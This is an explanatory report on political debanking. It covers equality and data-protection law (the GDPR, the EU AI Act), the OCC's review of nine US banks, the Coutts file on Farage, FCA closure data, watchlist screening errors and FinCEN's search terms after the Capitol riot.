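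Four of Australia's six states (Victoria, Queensland, Tasmania and Western Australia) and its two mainland territories protect political belief, conviction or activity, but New South Wales and South Australia do not. Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act explicitly covers banking and protects lawful political activity as well as belief, so a customer excluded for attending lawful demonstrations has a claim without needing to separate opinion from conduct. Federal employment law also protects political opinion, but only for workers.

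### Data protection law, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living individuals, so an organisation cannot invoke it on its own behalf, although its officers and members can. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data the person has manifestly made public, and a substantial public interest laid down in law.

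A company can process political data without recording anyone's party. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission required the head of a publicly funded body to file a declaration of interests that included his partner's name, and it would publish parts of the declaration online. The Court of Justice ruled that a name from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation was sensitive data. The same reasoning applies to politics, because a donation to a party reveals an opinion even if the bank's database lists it only as "outgoing payment".

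Later judgments widened the rule. The court held in 2023 that the inference need not be correct and that the company need not have intended to draw it. A year later it held that an order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the buyer only probably needs them. But no judgment fixes how strong the link must be. A party donation clearly counts as political data, while a postcode that correlates slightly with voting probably does not. An estimate attached to a named person is much closer to the donation. Austria's postal service used software to estimate residents' party sympathies from social and demographic data, and Austrian courts ordered it to stop processing the data of one man whom the software had linked to a party. He also sought €1,000 in compensation, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a claimant must prove actual harm, though the harm need not be serious.

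Once political data is in the file, whether a decision is lawful depends partly on whether a person or software made it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make one only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and in most cases the person can demand human review. The rule is stricter for political data, which a fully automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A councillor's party is public knowledge, so a company may be able to keep it on file, but that alone does not allow software to refuse the councillor because of it.

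In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no remedy, since the lender did not know how the agency had produced the score and the agency would not have to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells political or reputational risk scores to banks. It is less certain to apply to a watchlist match that bank staff investigate properly. Article 22 also covers decisions outside lending, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court applied it to the social network X.

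*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check had rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of which of her data the software had used and how. A formula alone would not be enough, but the company could show how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see. An investigator can therefore ask whether the result would have been different without the donation, the party membership or the news article.

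Britain has loosened its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, such as human review on request, but keeps the tighter restrictions for decisions that use political opinions or other sensitive data.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) covers software that infers its outputs from data. It may not cover a list of names or a fixed rule that staff wrote, even if its contents are political.

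The AI Act has banned certain forms of social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character, since February 2025. According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the software must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The score must then lead to worse treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers private companies as well as governments. It can also apply when a person makes the final decision, if the score was important enough to that decision. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that human involvement also matters under Article 22 of the GDPR.

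The guidelines' main examples include a city that withdraws benefits from residents who volunteer too little or return library books late, and a welfare agency that predicts fraud from behaviour on social platforms. None concerns party politics, but a lender that gave people lower scores for attending protests would closely resemble these cases, since protesting has no apparent connection with repaying a loan, whereas a lender that used only repayment records would not. The Commission also notes that the ban can cover unfair treatment that EU discrimination law does not, which is useful here because the equality directives do not mention politics. But its guidelines do not bind courts, and each case depends on what data the software used.

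The act separately bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as facial features. This ban would stop a bank from guessing applicants' politics from their passport photographs, but not from their posts or donations, which data protection law covers.

"High-risk" systems fall between the banned systems and the ordinary ones, and must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and bias. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, except credit software used to detect financial fraud. The list does not include opening an ordinary bank account, and often will not cover a bank's checks for money laundering.

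The classification also depends on how the software affects the decision. The European Commission gives examples on its AI Act help pages. A tool that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk, even though a caseworker makes the decision, because the flag can delay or suspend payment. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a caseworker who must read the relevant parts is not high-risk. Software that handles companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside the benefits category.

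The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for benefits and credit systems, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by October 2026. Software already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

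| AI Act provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | In force since 27 July 2026; optional |
| Right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define "high-risk" do not yet apply |
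| High-risk duties for benefits and credit systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The same regulation makes it easier to test for political bias. Article 9 of the GDPR normally bars auditors from using the data on people's political opinions that such tests need. The new Article 4a lets companies and agencies that build or use AI systems process this data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must then restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In explaining the change, the European Union specifically mentions eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences.

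Article 4a does not require anyone to run such a test on systems outside the high-risk category. It also does not help journalists or campaign groups that want to test a system from outside. The ban on sharing the data makes it harder for a company to bring in an independent auditor.

### A payment firm refuses a party branch

Suppose the local branch of a lawful political party wants to collect donations online and applies to a private payment firm. The firm's software checks the branch and its treasurer, finds hostile news articles about the party, calculates a high risk score and refuses the application. The firm says only that the branch is "outside our risk appetite".

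The branch is an organisation, so neither the Payment Accounts Directive nor the GDPR protects it. But the treasurer can ask for a copy of her own data, including any watchlist match and the articles the software linked to her name. If her data affected the score, she can argue that the firm processed her political opinions. If no person seriously reviewed the refusal, she can also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, though she would have to show that refusing the branch significantly affected her personally. Money-laundering law may allow the firm to withhold part of the file.

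Whether the branch has a claim depends heavily on where it is. In Belfast, the law protects political opinion in the provision of services, and the firm would have to answer evidence that it accepted other parties. A claim of direct discrimination is weak if the firm refuses every party. In London, the claimant would have to show that the firm acted because of a philosophical belief that passes the *Grainger* test, since party membership alone is not enough. A private firm in Munich could probably refuse the branch without breaking equality law, but a public savings bank there could not close the party's account merely because it considered the party extreme. The branch's members would have a better starting point in Manitoba, Quebec or Victoria than in Ontario or New South Wales.

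The AI Act adds little in this case. The Commission says that the social-scoring ban in principle does not cover organisations, although it might apply if the firm scored the branch by rating its officers as individuals over time. The firm is neither granting public benefits nor assessing an individual's credit, so the high-risk duties will not cover this system even in December 2027. The treasurer would have a much stronger case if a bank refused her a personal account because of the same articles. The Payment Accounts Directive would prohibit political discrimination against her and, for a basic account, normally entitle her to written reasons.

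## Investigating bank refusals from internal records

Whether a refusal like the one the party branch received is lawful often depends on the bank's reasons. The best evidence of those reasons is in the bank's own files, which customers seldom see. In the US, the OCC demanded documents from nine large banks. In Britain, the politician Nigel Farage used data protection law to get his file from the private bank Coutts, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, asked banks to count their account closures by reason. Much of what these inquiries found concerns reputation risk.

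### How banks assess reputation risk

The OCC's examiner handbook long defined reputation risk as a threat to a bank's finances "arising from negative public opinion". A bank could lose money, for example, if the public learned that it served an unpopular customer and other customers or investors left. But banks often considered only how serving a customer would look. The OCC reported in December 2025 that banks had restricted many industries mainly for that reason, rather than because of doubts about safe lending or compliance with the law.

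An assessment usually starts when the customer's industry appears on a restricted list, screening software finds hostile articles, or an employee recognises the name. The account manager then summarises the customer, the expected income and the criticism the bank might face. A compliance or reputation-risk team adds its opinion, often as a grade such as low, medium or high, and a committee of senior managers decides the difficult cases. The details vary between banks. One bank in the OCC's review told staff to escalate relationships "that could cause negative news coverage", and others gave clients in sensitive industries "environmental" and "social" ratings.

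A bank can check its credit scores against whether borrowers repay, but it can rarely check its grades of customers' reputational risk. If it turns a customer away, nobody learns whether a scandal would have happened. If it accepts the customer and bad press follows, the effect on profits is hard to isolate. Staff can therefore keep making the same mistake for years.

Suppose a bank reviews two charities, one that campaigns for more deportations and one that campaigns to stop them, and each has attracted ten hostile articles. If the standard is whether the customer "could embarrass the bank", the reviewer has to decide which newspapers matter and whose anger would cost the bank business. A reviewer who finds one cause repellent will easily imagine that the bank's customers do too. The charities can then get different grades without anyone breaking a rule. A standard that required evidence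 of a likely loss would leave less room for the reviewer's own views.

Some triggers for closer review depend on what a customer's opponents do. According to the OCC, parts of one bank required heightened review of customers that had experienced "community demonstrations, blockades and security threats". An abortion clinic and a coal mine could both qualify because of other people's actions. The rule applies regardless of political viewpoint, but whichever side protests more will subject its opponents to more scrutiny.

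Heightened review can also discourage applicants whom the bank never formally refuses. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said that banks had "created procedural frictions that achieved the same result as a practical matter" (*OCC Comptroller Gould*, 2026). That is plausible, but proving it would require data on how long escalated applications took and how many applicants gave up.

### The OCC's review of nine banks

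The OCC announced its review in September 2025, a month after Executive Order 14331 told regulators to look for political debanking. The review covered JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. The agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints from its own database and from other government and third-party sources. It also obtained about 50,000 documents from the banks, totaling some 420,000 pages, on their policies, procedures and decisions about individual customers, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement. The OCC could get this much material because a bank cannot easily refuse its own supervisor, an advantage few outside investigators have.

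The preliminary findings of December 2025 dealt mostly with industries, including coal, Arctic oil, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco and pornography. The banks had already described their environmental restrictions in public annual reports. For most of these industries, a restriction is little evidence of how a bank treats a customer's opinions.

The OCC found that most of the nine banks restricted services to private prisons, and that banks cited the industry's "controversial" lobbying "to increase incarceration rates". A bank that holds a company's lobbying against it is objecting to political advocacy as well as to a line of business. To find out which objection led to the restrictions, an investigator would check whether the same banks accepted a prison company that did no lobbying.

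Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the preliminary report a "nothing burger" and the banks' actions "100% legal", according to the trade publication Banking Dive. He objected that the OCC had found extra review of certain businesses but no denials of service. That slightly understates the December evidence, since some banks had said they would not serve companies earning a certain percentage of their revenue from coal. But the OCC had not identified any customer that a bank had turned away.

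### The cases in the October 2026 report

The OCC filled that gap when it released the full report on 14 October 2026. The report covers decisions between 2020 and September 2025 and describes particular customers, though the press accounts leave most of them unnamed.

PNC declined a line of credit to a media company in 2021, after employees had raised concerns about its conservative owners. One remark was that the owners' public views were contrary to the bank's values. This is strong evidence that politics entered the discussion, because the remark was about the owners' beliefs and did not mention an expected loss. To show that PNC would otherwise have lent the money, an investigator also needs the credit assessment and, ideally, the file on a similar company with liberal owners.

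Capital One turned away customers on both sides of politics. Brown lists organisations that supported abortion rights, a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights organisation. The bank may have avoided all political controversy, which would not be viewpoint discrimination, or different employees may have disliked different causes. The refusals alone can't show which explanation is right, but a list of the advocacy groups that Capital One accepted in the same years might. The education group's case also involves association, because the bank apparently considered endorsements by the group's political arm.

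JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined commercial services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. The edits look like concealment, but they could also have been a clumsy attempt to follow a policy that politics should not count. An investigator would want the original text, the name of whoever ordered the change, and its date. An edit made the week after the retailer complained would be much more incriminating than one made during a general clean-up of files. The investigator could also compare the bank's stated reasons for each refusal. If they kept changing while the retailer's finances did not, that would suggest a pretext.

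*OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a payment processor owned by one of the banks closed the account of a merchant who sold Trump and "Make America Great Again" merchandise. If the processor kept merchants who sold goods with other slogans and had similar sales and as many disputed payments, the message on the goods is the most likely reason for the closure.

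*OCC Comptroller Gould* reports that one bank refused to help a gun business sell shares to the public because the business's policies on lawful firearm sales did not meet the bank's standards. This case is less directly about viewpoint, since the bank's stated objection was to how the company sold guns, not to anyone's opinions.

Bank of America's treatment of a private prison company allows a rarer comparison, of one customer over time. The bank tried to revive the relationship after President Trump returned to office, although the underlying reputational risks had barely changed. This suggests that the bank's assessment depended on who was in power. It is weaker evidence that the bank was hostile to the customer's own opinions, because a change of government changes what regulators are likely to criticise, and a bank may adapt to that for commercial reasons.

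TD's concerns about the anti-immigration nonprofit probably cost the group nothing, since it did not qualify for the federal pandemic relief loan it wanted.

### How far the evidence goes

Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against customers and lawful businesses". The agency opened its announcement more cautiously, saying that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to denials or limits on service. The documents support the claim that such policies existed, and in several cases they show employees discussing a customer's politics before a refusal. They do not show discrimination in every case, and the individual decisions Brown describes come from five of the nine banks.

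The OCC acknowledged that it could not comprehensively quantify debanking or its cost to customers. Complaints come from people who suspect something is wrong and write in, and some have nothing to do with politics. The cases in the report are not a random sample of refusals, so dividing them by the number of customers would not give a reliable rate. The trend in complaints is also hard to interpret because in September 2025 the OCC added instructions to its website on how to report debanking, which probably encouraged more people to do so.

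Financial crime rules make it harder to tell why a bank refused a customer. Banks must vet customers for money laundering, and the OCC accepts that this can justify a refusal, but it warns that a bank can also use compliance as a "pretext". US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity, so an honest bank may look evasive. An investigator with access to the file can check whether staff recorded the suspicious payments before or after they discussed the customer's politics, and whether the bank kept other customers who made similar payments.

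### The banks' reply and the regulators' part

JPMorgan Chase responded that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices after past incidents. Most of the other banks referred Brown to the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group. It said the industry supports efforts to prevent such discrimination while maintaining sound risk management. Banks had previously blamed their restrictions on regulatory pressure, financial crime and ordinary risk management, according to a Reuters report that Mullick cites.

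The point about regulatory pressure has some force. About a sixth of the OCC's formal demands for correction over a decade mentioned reputation, and JPMorgan agrees with the administration that years of scrutiny made banks too cautious. Yet the OCC's December list of what it was looking for included the banks' policies, customers' complaints and the sharing of customer data with law enforcement, but not its own examiners' instructions. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC issues preliminary findings on its supervisory review* (2025), the agency accused the banks of making "inappropriate distinctions" between customers, some of which its own staff may have encouraged.

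Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* notes that banks must follow current requirements, though the same regulators may later punish them for doing so. Banks also struggle to defend themselves in public, since letters from examiners are confidential and a bank generally needs the regulator's permission to publish them. Independent reviewers would have to read the letters alongside the refusals. The letters might well explain the restrictions on digital assets, which banks often attributed to financial crime, but would less easily explain an employee's comment on the beliefs of a media company's owners.

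In Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026), banking experts attribute political motives to the report and insist that reputation risk is real. They have reason to be suspicious, since the president ordered the review after accusing banks of debanking conservatives and is suing one of the nine banks. The announcement also credits his administration with ending "the weaponization of finance". But the report includes refusals of abortion-rights groups and of an education group linked to Democrats, which a report written purely to support his complaint would be unlikely to include. A political motive could have influenced which cases the OCC selected and how it described them, but it would not change what bank employees wrote. Publishing the case files, with customers' names removed, would let outsiders check the selection.

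In December the OCC had promised to hold banks accountable for any unlawful debanking, and American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* noted that referrals to the Justice Department might follow. The October report did not immediately lead to fines. The lack of fines fits Levitin's second objection, that the conduct was legal, since federal credit law does not protect political viewpoint, but it does not show that the conduct was harmless or the evidence weak.

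### How much of this was automated

People appear to have made most of the decisions the OCC describes. Employees raised concerns about the media company and the nonprofit, and employees edited the retailer's records. Gould spoke of "opaque bureaucracies that empowered bank employees" to cut customers off. The merchandise seller may be an exception, because payment processors rely heavily on software, but Mullick does not report whether a person or a program closed that account.

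Automation matters more at the start of the process. A bank can easily turn a policy of extra review for customers with bad press into a setting in its screening software, which then determines whose files reach a committee. Human decisions can also feed back into software, since a refusal may be added to an internal list or to the past cases used to train a scoring model. If staff have already deleted the political remarks, the model is still trained on the refusal, but an auditor who inspects the data finds no sign of the reason for it. Banks that automate their reviews should therefore keep the original notes and every later version.

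### Trump's lawsuit against JPMorgan

President Trump sued JPMorgan Chase and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, in January 2026, demanding $5 billion and alleging that the bank had closed his accounts for political reasons. The bank denies a political motive. The closures themselves are not in dispute, because a former executive confirmed in a February 2026 court filing that JPMorgan had told Trump in February 2021 that it would close certain accounts.

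When Brown wrote in October 2026, the case still consisted of Trump's allegation and the bank's denial. The timing, a few weeks after the Capitol riot, is consistent with either hostility to Trump's politics or fear of investigations and lawsuits over the riot.

If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, Trump's lawyers could obtain the minutes and emails behind the decision. The most useful comparison would be with other prominent customers who faced similar legal trouble at the time, particularly any with different politics. Discovery is slower than a regulator's request and covers only what is relevant to the case, but the customer's lawyers can question the people who made the decision. A settlement could end the process before any of this evidence became public.

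### The Coutts file on Nigel Farage

In June 2023 Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, announced that his bank, Coutts, was closing his accounts. Coutts serves wealthy customers and belongs to NatWest Group. The BBC soon reported that Farage no longer met Coutts's financial threshold. The BBC later apologised because the report had been "incomplete and inaccurate", and NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed Farage's account with the BBC's journalist.

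Farage made a subject access request, which obliges an organisation to give people a copy of the personal data it holds on them, normally within a month. Coutts sent him about 40 pages, including minutes of its Wealth Reputational Risk Committee from November 2022, and he published them in July. Bank customers in the US have no general equivalent to the subject access request under federal law.

The committee had concluded that Farage's publicly stated views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation". It added that this was "not a political decision but one centred around inclusivity and Purpose". The file contained material on his support for Brexit, his alleged links to Russia and accusations of racism. According to the file, his account had also been below the bank's commercial criteria for some time, and Coutts planned to close it once his mortgage ended. Elsewhere,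 however, staff described his economic contribution as "sufficient to retain on a commercial basis".

The papers disproved the explanation that Coutts closed Farage's account for financial reasons alone. The committee's denial that the decision was political carries little weight, because the committee had just cited views that were central to his public career. But the papers do not prove that Coutts would have kept a client with the same finances and different opinions.

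Travers Smith, a law firm that NatWest hired to investigate, reported in October 2023 that Coutts's decision to close Nigel Farage's accounts was lawful and predominantly commercial, because the relationship was loss-making. It accepted that Coutts had also considered how his public statements might affect the bank's reputation. Farage dismissed the review as a whitewash. The firm could examine more records than Farage had, but the bank it was investigating paid for its work. The best test would be how Coutts treated other clients who fell below its commercial criteria. If it routinely let them stay, the commercial explanation is weak, and if it routinely closed their accounts, Farage's views may have made little difference. NatWest apologised and settled with Farage in March 2025 on confidential terms, so no court decided the question.

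That summer, the online bank Monzo told the True and Fair Party, founded by the anti-Brexit campaigner Gina Miller, that it would close the party's account. Monzo at first gave no reason, then said that it did not serve political parties. A list of any other parties with Monzo accounts would be enough to check whether it applied that rule to all parties. Farage's case was harder to check because the committee had judged one man's opinions.

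### The FCA's count

After the Farage affair, the government asked the FCA to find out how often banks closed accounts over customers' opinions. Banks closed a total of 343,350 accounts in 2021–22, up from 45,091 in 2016–17, according to figures released under freedom of information law. These totals do not show how many closures, if any, were made for political reasons.

The FCA collected data from 34 banks, building societies and payment firms for the year to June 2023 and published the results that September in *UK Payment Accounts: access and closures*. No firm reported closing an account primarily because of a customer's political views. Firms usually closed accounts for inactivity or suspected financial crime. They initially attributed a few closures to customers' opinions, but when questioned further said the reason was the customers' behaviour, such as racist language towards staff.

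This is useful evidence against the idea that banks had an openly political policy of closing accounts, but much weaker evidence that politics played no part. The firms classified their own decisions, at a time when admitting to a political closure would have caused a scandal. The word "primarily" also excludes cases with mixed motives. By Travers Smith's account, even Farage's closure would count as commercial, so a bank could truthfully report zero cases to the FCA even if a committee had discussed a customer's opinions at length. The FCA treated the result as provisional and planned further work, including on closures that firms had attributed to reputation risk.

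Business accounts pose the same problem. In early 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from large banks showing that they had closed more than 140,000 small business accounts in a year. The banks attributed some of these closures to "risk appetite", a label that could cover a gun dealer, a firm with unexplained cash or a campaign group the bank found embarrassing.

Britain has since changed its rules on account closures. For open-ended contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank or payment firm must normally give 90 days' notice instead of two months. It must also explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime. The new rules do not cover older contracts or rejected applicants. When they do apply, an investigator can compare the firm's written explanation with its internal file.

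### Combining complaints, files and counts

| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | Which banks, services and groups deserve a closer look, and when refusals happened | The bank's motive, or the share of all customers affected |
| Internal files | What staff knew and wrote about a particular customer, and in what order | How common such cases are, or motives that nobody wrote down |
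| Counts reported by banks | How many accounts banks closed, and the trend, by the banks' own categories | Whether the categories are honest, or whether politics was a secondary reason |

A regulator could use a random sample of files to estimate how many refusals were political, a question that both the OCC and the FCA left open. Suppose it drew 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 refusals at random, and two reviewers independently checked each file for evidence of a political reason. If they found ten such cases, the best estimate would be 1% of refusals, or 1,000 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 500 to 1,800. If they found none, the true number could still be as high as about 300, because the rule of three puts the upper limit at about three divided by the sample size, or 0.3%.

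The sample should include applications that customers abandoned during heightened review, since these never appear as refusals. The reviewers should record every political reason they find, even those that seem secondary, so that a case like Farage's would count. They would still miss anything that staff never wrote down or had already deleted. To limit deletions, the regulator should order the banks to preserve their records, including backups, before it announces what it is looking for.

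## Checking watchlists, media screening and keyword searches

Software usually screens customers long before a committee discusses them. It checks names against watchlists, searches for adverse media coverage and monitors payments for suspicious patterns or words. This is the most automated part of financial exclusion, and a single false entry can affect a customer at several banks.

### From a match to a closed account

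Governments and the United Nations issue sanctions lists, and a bank that finds a customer on one must normally freeze the account. Lists of politically exposed persons cover people in prominent public office, such as ministers and judges, and their relatives and close associates, because these people are in a position to take bribes. A match calls for closer checks rather than refusal, and it depends on the office held, regardless of party. Since January 2024, British law has required banks to treat domestic office-holders as a lower risk than foreign ones. Companies that sell commercial watchlists combine these official names with others their researchers have collected from court records, regulators' notices and the press, so a person can be listed without any public authority having made a decision about them.

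Suppose a watchlist contains "Mohammed Rahman, born 1971" and a bank has a customer called Muhammad Rehman, born in 1974. The software allows for different spellings and scores the names' similarity, perhaps at 88 out of 100. If the bank's threshold is 85, the match becomes an alert. An analyst compares dates of birth, nationalities and addresses, then discards the alert or passes it to a senior colleague. The colleague may keep the customer, ask questions, report the customer to the authorities or recommend closing the account.

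An analyst can often establish within minutes that a customer is not the person on the list. When the match is correct, judging whether that person belongs on the list is much harder, because the analyst may see only a category and a short summary. Most political complaints are about how someone has been categorized rather than mistaken identity.

Adverse media screening has a similar weakness. A program that looks for a name near the word "extremism" will find suspects, but also victims, journalists and researchers. It will find campaigners more often than most people because newspapers write about them more. It can also find accusations that a court rejected years ago, if the articles are still online.

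Transaction monitoring uses rules, such as a limit on repeated cash deposits, and sometimes keywords or merchant category codes, the four-digit numbers that card networks assign to types of business. An American bank that detects a possible offence must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks filed 4.6 million of these reports in 2023, according to *Financial Surveillance in the United States*, a House Judiciary Committee staff report from December 2024. Banks risk large fines if they fail to report but have legal immunity if they report too much, so they often file defensively. A report does not close an account, but a bank that has filed several may decide that the customer is not worth the effort of keeping.

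### Why most alerts are false

The accuracy of an alert depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is before any system acts on it. Take a bank with a million customers, of whom one in 10,000, or 100 people, finance terrorism. Its software detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That gives 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, since 1% of the 999,900 innocent customers is 9,999. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore:

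(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Only about one alert in 100 is right, although the software is "99% accurate" in both directions. Better detection hardly helps, as these variations on the example show:

| Assumption | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Software detects every true case | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
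| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One customer in 100 is a true case | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Human review removes many of the errors, but not enough. If reviewers in the original example clear 95% of the innocent customers and uphold 95% of the correct alerts, 94 guilty customers and 500 innocent ones remain. A bank that closed all those accounts would be wrong about five times out of six. Reviewers who discard nearly every alert may also become careless, or start to single out files that contain a vivid political detail.

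False alarms can also affect one political group more than another. For example, two groups might each have 100,000 customers, including ten true cases. If a keyword search has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% in the first group and 1.5% in the second, about 500 innocent customers in the first and 1,500 in the second receive extra scrutiny. Both groups have the same share of true cases, so the difference comes entirely from the search.

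The calculation assumes that the list's information about people is accurate. If a bank matched a customer to the entry about them, it would record a success even if the information in that entry was false.

### World-Check and the Finsbury Park mosque

World-Check is a subscription database that banks use to check customers. While Thomson Reuters owned it, the database listed Finsbury Park Mosque, in north London, in the category "Terrorism". The mosque was notorious in the early 2000s for its extremist preacher Abu Hamza, but Inforrm (2017), a blog on media law, notes that it has been run entirely lawfully since 2005.

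In July 2014 HSBC told the mosque that it would close the account because serving the mosque now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". Other banks refused the mosque as a customer, and it eventually opened an account with a Qatari bank, according to the Islington Tribune's *News agency’s ‘sorry’ over Finsbury Park Mosque ‘terrorism’ allegations*. The mosque learned of its World-Check profile only when the BBC told it in June 2015. It sued for libel, which did not require access to HSBC's files.

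Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017) reproduces the best record of the case, the agreed statement that the parties' lawyers read in court in February 2017. Thomson Reuters admitted that its World-Check profile of the mosque had falsely alleged grounds to suspect continuing connections to terrorism. The profile had relied on press reports and allegations from long before the mosque's reorganisation. Thomson Reuters apologised, removed the allegations and paid damages, which IBTimes UK (2017) put at £10,000. Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reports that World-Check had also used Wikipedia as a source for linking groups to suspected terrorism.

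The statement proves that the label was false and that subscribers read it, but not that the label caused HSBC's decision, which the mosque only "infers". The inference is reasonable because a terrorism label would alarm any bank, but HSBC could have independently read the old articles that the label was based on. HSBC's match log would show whether a World-Check alert came before the decision.

World-Check listed the mosque because of its supposed association with terrorists, and nothing in the statement suggests that it objected to the mosque's current opinions. Religion may have made the old association seem more credible, but proving that would require comparing the mosque with other organisations that had replaced a disgraced leadership. A lawyer for the mosque told IBTimes UK that 25 to 30 others had come forward believing that the database listed them. The problem may therefore be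 wider, but we can't tell from that number how many entries were false.

### Search terms after the Capitol riot

After the riot of 6 January 2021, FinCEN and the FBI asked banks to help find participants and people who might attack the presidential inauguration two weeks later. In 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published two staff reports on these requests, based on bank documents and interviews with officials. The reports include the best available evidence for the claim in Executive Order 14331 that the government encouraged banks to flag customers based on political words and where they shopped.

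A FinCEN document suggested searching messages on the payment service Zelle for terms including "MAGA" and "TRUMP", the two most prominent in the House Judiciary Committee's report of March 2024. National Review reports that the full list, in an attachment sent on 15 January 2021, also included "Biden", "Pelosi" and "Kamala", as well as "Storm the" and "civil war". The committee itself listed "PELOSI", "PENCE" and "SCHUMER" in a letter to the ticketing company Eventbrite. According to Fox News, the Treasury confirmed in February 2024 that the terms had included "antifa" as well as "MAGA", and pointed out that the exchanges with banks had begun under President Trump.

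The Democrats' names were probably included to find threats against them, so the list was not simply a search for conservatives. It was still a poor tool, since a payment marked "Trump" could be for a campaign cap or a protest against him, and Kamala is a common Indian first name. "Patriot", another term on the list, would also match purchases of tickets to New England Patriots games. Unless a bank combined these words with evidence of violence, it would mostly collect lawful political expression and coincidental matches.

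The merchant codes came from a different document, a set of slides on finding "potential active shooters" and terrorists that a bank prepared and FinCEN distributed. The slides, quoted by Jordan (2024), the committee's chairman, suggested codes for small arms and sporting goods, with shop names such as Cabela's and Dick's Sporting Goods. National Review identifies the bank as KeyBank and says the shop names were meant to narrow the very broad codes. Buying a gun or a tent is conduct rather than opinion, though in the US it also correlates with politics.

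Another passage has led to the complaint that FinCEN treated buying religious texts as a sign of extremism. As quoted by Jordan, it lists purchases of books, "including religious texts", together with subscriptions to "other media containing extremist views". On the most natural reading, the books also had to contain extremist views, but a bank sees only the name of the bookshop and the price, so it could not have told which books did.

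The strongest evidence of political labelling is a KeyBank slide that FinCEN emailed to other banks. The slide listed "Domestic Extremist" groups, including the Center for Immigration Studies, a Washington think tank that argues for less immigration. That label is based on the organisation's politics or associations rather than on any payment. FinCEN gave the bank's private judgment some official weight by circulating the slide.

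### What Bank of America handed over

A retired FBI analyst, George Hill, testified that Bank of America had given the bureau a "huge list" of people who used its cards in Washington around 6 January, with gun buyers at the top. Another FBI official, Steven Jensen, said the bank had acted of its own accord. The documents contradict that. On 15 January an FBI employee emailed the bank three criteria:

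- purchases in Washington on 5 or 6 January;
- hotel or Airbnb bookings in the area for dates around the inauguration;
- any past purchase from a weapons seller, generally within six months.

These criteria describe lawful conduct and don't mention a party or an opinion. They would have matched a Democratic hunter visiting relatives as readily as a Trump supporter at the rally, but they would have affected Trump's supporters more because so many had travelled to Washington that week. In this case, the search terms are better evidence of what the FBI was looking for than the politics of the people it found.

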